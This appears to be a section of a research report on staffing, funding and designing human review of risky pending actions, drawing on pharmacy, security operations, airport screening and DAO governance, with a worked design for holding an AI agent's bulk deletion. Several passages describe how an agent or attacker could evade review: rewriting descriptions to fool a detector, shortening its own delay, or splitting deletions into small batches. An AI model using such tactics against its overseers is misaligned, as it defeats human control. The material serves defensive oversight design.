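The formula also uses a fixed time per item, but people under pressure can work faster. Five reviewers could review all 209 flagged actions by spending 8.6 minutes on each instead of ten. No action would lapse, but the reviewers might miss more problems.

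Hospital pharmacists, who check doctors' medication orders, provide some of the best evidence on how many reviewers a delay needs. In *Prescribing errors during hospital inpatient care*, Tully and Buchan (2009) had pharmacists at an 880-bed English teaching hospital record the errors they found during routine work on 38 randomly chosen days. The pharmacists reviewed 33,012 new orders and found errors in 10.5% of them. On the busiest days they found 40% fewer errors than at other times (95% confidence interval 33% to 46%).

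Each additional chart a pharmacist checked was associated with 1.9% fewer errors found, after adjustment for other factors. If that effect compounds, 20 extra charts would mean about 32% fewer errors found. But the study counted only errors that pharmacists recorded, and a busy pharmacist may correct an error without writing it down.

A year-long study in Houston measured the errors that 50 pharmacists made or missed across about 1.9 million orders. Pharmacy Times reports 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 for 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400. More orders mean more chances to make a mistake, but errors more than tripled between the first two groups while the typical number of orders only about doubled.

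At 400 orders in an eight-hour shift, a pharmacist has 72 seconds for each. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015) reports that the Houston researchers called for more research to find a safe limit. They had only 92 errors, all from voluntary reports. English pharmacists found errors in about one order in ten, so the Houston reports probably missed a great many.

Overload is easier to see in security operations centers because analysts leave alerts untouched. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells detection software. Security teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They said that they couldn't deal with 67% of them and that 83% were false. At ten minutes each, reading every alert would take about 125 analysts, and reading only the third that teams did deal with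 would take about 41. Vectra benefits from making the problem look large, but half as many alerts would still be too many for most teams.

Counting staff can also be misleading. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) used the dates when software flaws entered and left an organization's backlog to estimate how many people were working on them and how fast. The estimated headcount stayed near 110, but the number of flaws fixed fell from about 33 a day to 14. The flaws may have become harder, or the staff may have had other work. A manager who planned by headcount would have expected more than twice as many fixes as the team made.

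### Round-the-clock cover

If each employee works 40 hours a week, one seat staffed at all hours needs at least 4.2 people. Leave, illness and training raise this to about five. The Virginia Department of Corrections used 5.13 for its prisons, and the Association of State Correctional Administrators calculated 5.10 for Nevada's.

Round-the-clock coverage is expensive mainly when the queue is small. Ten employees can read about the same number of flagged actions whether they fill six seats during the day or two around the clock. A DAO with one proposal a week has perhaps an hour of reading to do, but it would need five people to guarantee that someone sees the proposal within 30 minutes. With a seven-day delay, one person who checks every weekday could do the job, with a substitute for holidays. A longer delay can't make up for too few reviewing hours, but it can greatly reduce the number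 of people who have to wait for something to review.

Small organizations can also share reviewers. Schneider (2013) found that pharmacists' interventions rose from 15 to 98 a week after they began reviewing hospital orders remotely. A remote reviewer who covers several small hospitals or DAOs can stay busy at hours when each has almost nothing to review.

### Who can press stop?

In security operations centers, the person who spots a problem often can't stop it. According to *Ask Me Anything* (2017), first-line analysts typically have little or no authority to act on a suspected attack, so they escalate it. MITRE's *New book guides security operations center operators in enhancing digital defenses* lists 11 strategies for running such a center, and the second is to give it the authority to do its job.

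Suppose a reviewer is on duty at all hours, but the only person who can cancel an action works 40 hours a week. If the delay is 30 minutes, the organization can stop actions only about 24% of the time, even though it pays for round-the-clock review. Keeping someone on duty at all hours to cancel actions would take another five people. An on-call rota is cheaper, but whoever is on call has to wake up, understand the problem and act before the delay ends.

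When a group holds the power to cancel, as in many DAOs, enough of its members have to respond in time. If any two of three signers can cancel, and each has an 80% chance of responding in time, the group succeeds about 90% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the group succeeds 22% of the time, which is worse than if one signer held the power alone. These figures assume that the signers' availability is independent, so three signers who sleep at the same hours would do worse at night.

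It is often better to let the reviewer pause an action and leave the final decision to someone senior. A mistaken pause delays the action by only a few hours, and the senior person doesn't have to be awake when the pause happens. For attacks already under way, ENS has gone further and adopted an agreement that authorizes outside rescuers in advance, because its usual process would be too slow. The agreement can save money during a theft, but it doesn't give anyone the power to cancel a suspicious proposal that is still pending.

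Expertise can be a bottleneck too. If 5% of the 209 flagged actions need a specialist for two hours each, the organization needs four specialists, but if half do, it needs 35. Training first-line reviewers to resolve more cases may therefore save more than hiring another one.

### Who pays for the reading?

Salaried reviewers are paid whether or not they find anything, which suits a queue where almost everything is harmless, but they are expensive. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* estimated that an analyst costs $70 an hour and an average alert costs about $80, including the harder investigations. At 209 alerts a day, that comes to about $6.1 million a year, or about $0.9 million if every alert took only ten minutes. Employers usually fix their budgets in advance, so the queue can grow beyond what the staff can review.

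If filers pay a fee, as in merger review, revenue grows with the number of items. A ten-minute review costs about $12 at $70 an hour, which a legitimate proposer could easily afford. But hiring and training reviewers takes time, so fees help little with a sudden surge. A company that runs its own AI agents can't collect outside fees, though it could charge each department for the reviews its agents cause.

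Bounties have the same weakness for proposals as for rollups, because they pay only for discoveries. If one proposal in 1,000 is hostile and reading each one costs $12, a reader spends about $12,000 per hostile proposal. The bounty has to exceed that even if the reader catches every one and has no competitors. If ten equally good readers compete, each wins a tenth of the bounties, so the bounty has to exceed $120,000. Attention challenges avoid this problem by rewarding or enforcing the checking itself.

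Even a free volunteer service needs funding. The Security Alliance (SEAL) is a nonprofit whose volunteers help cryptocurrency projects and users during attacks. Its hotline, SEAL 911, is free and open at all hours. SEAL says donations and matching funds keep its work running.

In fall 2026, SEAL sought a combined $370,000 for three other initiatives, which share intelligence about threats, publish security guidance and make audits easier to find. Harrison (2026), in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*, reports that the three had received $206 by late November, though the fundraising round had opened in mid-September. After a SEAL contributor drew attention to the shortfall, donations rose to about $47,000, but no initiative had yet raised the 25% of its goal it needed to qualify for more money. In one recent week, SEAL's contributors had worked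 on 85 cases involving more than $38 million in losses.

Harrison notes that SEAL has other donors despite the shortfall, including the Ethereum Foundation and several investment firms. Earlier in 2026, TheDAO Security Fund, which distributes money left over from a DAO that collapsed after a hack in 2016, gave 133.7 ETH to the SEAL 911 volunteers and 69 ETH to SEAL. It also promised the volunteers 0.1337 ETH a day. The daily amount was worth a little over $200 at November prices, enough for about three hours of an analyst's time at $70 an hour. Staffing one seat around the clock for a year would cost about $613,000 at that rate.

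SEAL's difficulty raising money isn't surprising, because people can benefit from its work without paying. Matching funds can help, but the spring 2026 round used quadratic funding, which gives more to a project with many small donors than to one with a single large donor who gives the same total. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* reports 134 projects and $315,000 in direct donations. A group that reads proposals and only rarely finds a theft may struggle to attract as many donors as one that rescues people's money.

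Two other kinds of funding, stipends and endowments, are steadier. The Ethereum Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026) describes stipends that the foundation and three partners gave to 17 people for six months of security work. A stipend pays for time, like a salary, but someone has to renew it. An endowment can last much longer, but its income can fall. Bankless reports that TheDAO Security Fund planned to invest 69,420 ETH to earn about $8 million a year for security grants. The fund's holdings fell from about $220 million when it announced the plan to about $116 million by late November. At the same rate of return, the yearly income would have fallen to about $4.2 million just as attacks were increasing.

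Volunteers and bounties help, but a DAO with a large treasury should also pay at least one person to read its proposals. Even if it receives ten proposals a month and each takes two hours to read, this would cost about $17,000 a year at $70 an hour.

### The cost of too much review

Review delays good actions along with bad ones. US hospitals generally have a pharmacist check medication orders before a patient gets the drug, but *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes an exception for critically ill patients, because waiting for the check could harm them.

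Reviewers also stop some harmless actions by mistake. In the Pix simulation with six analysts, the bank's system wrongly refused about 404 legitimate payments in 20 days, and analysts made 361 of those refusals. With three analysts there were 127, because most alerts expired before anyone could refuse the payments. This doesn't justify a smaller team, since victims lost far more money to fraud with three analysts. With the weakest detector the researchers tested, a rule that automatically blocks the most suspicious payments refused about 423,000 legitimate ones. The researchers estimated that the total cost was nearly eight times the amount the fraudsters were trying to steal.

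Whether to read an item depends on the chance that it is harmful, q, and the loss it would cause, H. Let r be the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful item, c the cost of reading one, f the chance of wrongly stopping a harmless one, and D the cost of that mistake. Reading is worthwhile when:

q × r × H > c + (1 − q) × f × D

Suppose reading an action costs $12, reviewers catch 70% of harmful actions and wrongly stop 3% of harmless ones, and each wrongful stop costs $100. Nine of the 209 flagged actions are harmful, so reading all 209 is worthwhile if a harmful action would cost more than about $490. Only one of the 9,791 unflagged actions is harmful, so reading all of those is worthwhile only if that one action would cost more than about $210,000.

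Most of what a coding agent does could never cause serious damage, and an organization that hired 278 people to read all of it would waste most of their time. But a transfer that could empty a treasury of several million dollars is worth ten minutes of a reviewer's time, even if the detector doesn't flag it.

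## What should reviewers see, and what should make them look?

A reviewer can assess a pending action in ten minutes only if they can find out what it would do, and most DAO proposals make that hard.

### Checking descriptions against code

Ma and colleagues collected about 122,000 proposals from 16,427 DAOs on nine blockchains. Roughly four-fifths came from XDAO, a platform where members submit code with no description to compare it against, so the researchers checked only the other 25,051.

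For each proposal, a language model picked out the sentences that described the code. A program then broke those sentences into an action, its target and details such as an amount. A second program decoded the payload into named functions and values, and a third checked whether each one appeared in the description. Only 34% of these proposals described their code's actions at all, and under 30% of those did so completely.

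Most of the missing descriptions came from one platform, Aragon, where 90% of proposals did not describe their code. On the other platforms, about 79% of proposals described their code, but only 20% did so completely. The test was also strict, because the software could count a description as incomplete if it linked to a page with the details instead of stating them.

Ma and colleagues then ran their checks on 13 known attacks and flagged all of them, but the checks also flagged about 90% of ordinary proposals. Twelve of the 13 attacks failed the comparison of description and code, and a program that flagged 90% of proposals at random would catch all 12 about 28% of the time. The other attack, on Tornado Cash, failed a separate check for whether anyone could replace the code after the vote. That check flagged no ordinary proposals, so it is a much more useful warning.

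Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, built a more selective detector for DAOs on Ethereum. It works in four steps:

1. The software copies the state of the blockchain just after someone submits a proposal.
2. On the copy, it casts votes from the accounts of past voters, skips ahead through any delay and executes the proposal. It records every transfer and every other change.
3. A language model has to quote the words in the description that account for each recorded action.
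4. For risky actions, such as transfers and changes of ownership, the quoted words must include an address, an amount or a named operation. A vague phrase doesn't count.

Everything the software needs is public from the moment of submission, so members could see the result before they vote.

Two experts labelled 3,864 proposals by hand. The detector caught 98.3% of those with a mismatch, and 81.7% of the proposals it flagged had one. Making the model quote its evidence greatly improved detection. In a smaller test, GPT-4o caught 47% of mismatched proposals when the researchers asked only whether the code hid anything, and 83% when it had to find support for each action. Claude Fable 5 improved from 35% to 86%. Human reviewers might also do better if they had to match each action to a stated reason, but the study didn't test this.

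The software flagged 671 of 10,190 proposals that DAOs had already carried out. The researchers confirmed 544 mismatches and judged 69 of them malicious and 475 careless. About one in ten flagged proposals was therefore malicious, compared with roughly one in 150 overall, and a reviewer would have had to read only 7% of the queue.

Some of the 69 were crude. A proposal at Aggregated Finance had only the letter "a" as its description, yet it passed and moved 90 ETH. A better disguised proposal at Fei DAO described a token trade much like one that members had already approved, but its code would have given an attacker control of the DAO's contracts.

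An attacker can also rewrite a description to fool the detector. In tests, attackers who had the detector's exact instructions succeeded about 30% of the time, and those who knew only the published method succeeded about 20% of the time. The attacking model was no stronger than the detector, so a stronger one might succeed more often. A trial run at submission would probably miss a trick like the one at Tornado Cash, where the harmful code was added later.

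### What a readable item contains

Cai and colleagues recommend that DAOs show members a preview of a proposal's effects before the vote. The table extends that idea to pending actions in general. Its questions are inferred from the cases in earlier sections, since nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers who see the answers reject more harmful actions.

| Question | What to show | Where it might have helped |
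|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | One plain sentence, based on a trial run | Fei DAO, where a "trade" gave away control |
| What changes? | Old and new values side by side | Moonwell, where a token's price fell from about $2,200 to $1.12 |
| Who proposed it? | The account, its age and its earlier proposals | Term Finance, where the proposer was a six-minute-old contract |
| How does it differ from past items? | A comparison with the most similar ones | Tornado Cash, where a familiar proposal had an extra function |
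| Can anyone undo it? | Who could reverse it, and how fast | Moonwell, where a correction took five days |

The proposer shouldn't write what reviewers see. The DAO website Tally can display a simulated result, but Cai and colleagues point out that the proposer supplies it, so voters can't be sure it matches the payload. The same problem arises when an AI agent summarizes its own request. Separate software should write the summary from the frozen command, and the raw command should be one click away in case the summary is wrong.

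A good summary won't help much with an error that appears only in unusual conditions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment where people supervised a coding agent whose work contained a hidden defect. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge would not have exposed the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 of 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects, people produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and even then they didn't always catch it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), describing what is probably the same experiment, says that the 36 participants felt confident because they had run generic checks.

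A summary of an agent's action should suggest a specific test that would fail if the action were wrong. It should also link to the steps the agent took, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone.

### Getting the item to a particular person

A readable summary is useless if it goes to a queue that nobody opens or to a shared inbox like the one that received OpenAI's warning about Medicare. It should go to one named person, which also avoids the diffusion of responsibility that comes with alerting a group.

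Hospitals have studied this problem because a missed test result can kill a patient. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* describes one important and largely preventable way that patients miss follow-up care, in which the laboratory's positive result never properly reaches the clinician who ordered the test. An organization that relies on alerts should therefore send trial alerts regularly to check that they arrive.

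Requiring recipients to acknowledge alerts shows the organization which ones nobody has opened, although an acknowledgement proves only that someone clicked. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* examined an Australian emergency department before and after it introduced electronic acknowledgement. In the month before, staff recorded having seen only 70.6% of 1,654 radiology reports for discharged patients. Doctors may have read some of the other 487 without recording it, but the hospital had no easy way to know which.

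If the reviewer doesn't acknowledge an alert, it should go to someone else. *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* reports a survey in which clinicians rated proposed changes by how helpful they would be. They rated a standard procedure for when the responsible clinician is away highest, followed by electronic verification that someone had reviewed the result. These ratings are the opinions of people who handle such results every day, not measured effects.

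Escalation can make up for a lot of individual unreliability. If each of three people has an 80% chance of answering, and the software tries them in turn, the chance that nobody answers is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This calculation assumes their absences are unrelated, which would be false if, for example, all three were at the same conference.

Urgent alerts also have to be rare. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reports on focus groups with 44 staff at two US veterans' medical facilities. Doctors there received many alerts they considered unnecessary along with those for abnormal results, and participants asked for better ways to display and track critical alerts.

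### Do warnings work better if they keep changing?

Anderson, Vance and their colleagues have spent several years testing whether a warning holds people's attention longer if its appearance changes. In an early study they scanned the brains of people looking at 12 variations. Four held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or grow.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) extended this to five days, scanning 15 people's brains once a day. Activity in visual areas fell as warnings repeated, and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week. Attention fell less for warnings that changed appearance than for those that stayed the same.

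Attention in a scanner may not affect what people do, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. They built an app store and asked 102 students to install and rank three apps every weekday on their own phones. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app whose warning listed one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. Some students always saw the same warning design, while the others saw designs that kept changing.

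| Warning design | Refused risky apps at the start | Refused risky apps after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Changing the design prevented about two-thirds of the decline. But by the end, students who saw the changing design were still accepting about one risky app in four, even though they had explicit instructions and had been told they could lose course credit for doing this too often. More than a third of the warnings they saw listed a risky permission, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a queue where one item in 1,000 is harmful. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether people eventually get used to the changing design.

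These results don't fit easily with those of Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians' responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Clinicians may pay more attention because the patient's safety is at stake, or the reminders may have been more useful.

People can miss changes to the content of a familiar message. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which participants got used to a dialog box before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

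Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) found in *The Fog of Warnings* that people who had grown used to everyday notifications were less responsive to new security warnings that resembled them. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. An approval request for a dangerous action therefore shouldn't look like a request to search files. Requiring a different button or a typed answer may help more than changing the color.

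### Seeded tests at airports

Airport security has the longest experience with seeded tests. A system called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener checking the images presses a button on seeing a threat and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many fakes must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

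The system measures how well screeners detect threats, and it is also meant to improve detection by making threats less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. The fake threats might therefore encourage a fuller search.

There is good evidence that seeded tests measure how well screeners detect real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million seeded tests of 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of those items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the seeded tests had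 almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

The evidence for improvement is much weaker. Buser and colleagues didn't compare screeners who worked with and without the fakes, so we can't tell from their results whether seeding helped anyone find more threats. The airport added fakes to only 2.9% of images, and people in experiments miss many targets when targets are that rare. Scores rose over the four years, but screeners may have learned to recognize the fakes in the library. A much higher rate of seeding might reduce misses, but screeners would spend more time on tests.

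High scores can also be misleading. By the end of the study, screeners were finding roughly nine in ten fakes, a higher share than in the covert tests. One possible reason is that the fakes are easier to find than the items covert testers choose. Visual flaws in the fakes seem to explain little of the difference. Screeners in the 2022 study judged that 34% of the images they rated contained a visual flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimate that removing the one type of flaw that made threats easier to find would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

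Another limit is the number of tests each reviewer needs. Buser and colleagues found that separating stronger screeners from weaker ones with modest reliability took about 100 tests per person, and more as scores approached the maximum. Busy queues can supply that many. If fakes made up 3% of the 209 flagged actions a day in the staffing example, six reviewers would each see about one a day and reach 100 in about 100 working days. At the same 3%, a DAO with ten proposals a month would need about 28 years. A small organization can still use an occasional seeded test to check whether anyone is reading the queue, which takes far fewer tests than ranking the reviewers.

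The airport system also had no usable record of false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fake, so an organization should track how often reviewers stop harmless items too.

Somebody also has to use the results. In 2016, GAO found that US airports had not sent complete threat image projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The gaps limited the use of the results in training. In related testimony, GAO said that Transportation Security Administration officials did not systematically analyze test results for national trends.

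### Planting fakes among an AI agent's actions

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI agents in their own research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of the agents' activity and measure the share that neither AI monitors nor people catch. According to the paper, nobody has published results from such a test of the people who work behind those monitors. Anthropic's test of 1,053 hired testers comes close, but the participants approved commands one at a time, and Anthropic tested its automated reviewer separately.

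Regulators may eventually ask for this kind of evidence. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests of the EU AI Act's oversight rule will range from simple checklists to studies of whether reviewers notice bad outputs and intervene.

A fake has to be harmless even if everyone approves it, as Anthropic's was. It should go only to the reviewer's private feed, because if a fake theft appeared in a DAO's public queue, members might panic and an attacker could later pass off a real theft as a test. Reviewers also need a rule to treat every suspicious item as real until the system marks it as fake.

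### A worked design: one action, held for 24 hours

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's customer records. At 10:00 on a Tuesday, it asks to delete 40,000 accounts that it has classified as duplicates. The company's software holds any bulk deletion for 24 hours, whether or not the agent thinks it is risky.

The design below combines the measures in this section. The combination is untested, and the times in it are judgment calls. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on overseeing AI as either conceptual or based on artificial tasks, so even the measures supported by evidence may work differently in a real company.

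| Hour | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software freezes the exact command and list of accounts, runs the deletion on a copy and writes a summary | Evidence from DAO proposals that trial runs expose mismatches; use with agents is inference |
| 0 | It alerts one named reviewer, with a design and sound that it uses for nothing else | Experiments on warnings |
| 1 | If the reviewer hasn't acknowledged the alert, it phones them | Inference |
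| 2 | If there is still no answer, it phones a named backup | Clinicians' opinions; the timing is inference |
| 4 | It phones the manager on duty | Inference |
| 6 | If someone has acknowledged the alert but not decided, the backup gets the item too | Inference |
| 23 | It sends a last notice to all three people | Inference |
| 24 | The deletion runs if someone has approved it and nobody has objected; otherwise the software cancels it | Inference from the costs of a wrong deletion and a delay |

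The summary might state that the action permanently deletes 40,000 accounts, that 6,100 of them placed an order this month, and that the agent's ten previous clean-ups deleted fewer than 300 each. It might also suggest opening five of those 6,100 accounts to check whether they are duplicates.

Suppose the reviewer is ill and misses the 11:00 phone call, and the backup picks up at noon. She opens the five accounts, finds that they belong to different people who share an address, and cancels the deletion at 12:20. If she had suspected a mistake but not been sure, she could have put the deletion on hold and asked for more information, much as regulators do when they issue a second request in a merger review.

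If nobody had answered, the software would have cancelled the deletion at 10:00 on Wednesday. The agent could propose it again, but the new request would start another 24-hour wait. Cancelling is the better default here because duplicate accounts do little harm if they stay for another week. It would be a poor default for an action that has to happen, such as renewing a security certificate before it expires.

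Because an action doesn't go ahead if nobody responds, the phone calls mainly protect useful work. Without them, requests for good deletions would often expire, and annoyed managers might switch the system to automatic approval. The calls don't stop a reviewer from answering promptly and approving the wrong thing. If reviewers catch 70% of harmful actions, the other 30% still go through. The company can estimate its own catch rate with seeded tests.

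A deletion approved at noon still waits until the delay ends, so a colleague who notices a problem that evening can object. Urgent repairs need a separate route, such as one that requires two people to sign.

### No pending action can shorten its own delay

To keep a pending action from removing its own delay, as one did at Term Finance, the software can fix each action's earliest start time when someone proposes it:

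earliest start = time of proposal + delay in force at that time

If the customer-records agent included an instruction to set the delay to zero, the deletion would still wait until 10:00 on Wednesday. The new delay would apply only to later proposals.

An agent could still attack in two steps, first getting someone to approve a shorter delay and then proposing the deletion. A change to the delay should therefore count as a high-stakes action, and only a person should be able to propose one. Reviewers should also be able to see who can change the delay. Ma and colleagues found 555 DAOs where someone other than the DAO's own voting contract controlled privileged functions. At one of them, a developer acting alone could change the length of the voting period.

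The same protection should cover the list of reviewers, the alerts, the program that writes the summaries and the threshold for a hold. Any edit to the frozen command should restart the 24 hours, since approval of one list of accounts does not extend to another. The threshold should also apply to running totals. Otherwise the agent could delete the same 40,000 accounts in 200 batches of 200, each too small to trigger a review.
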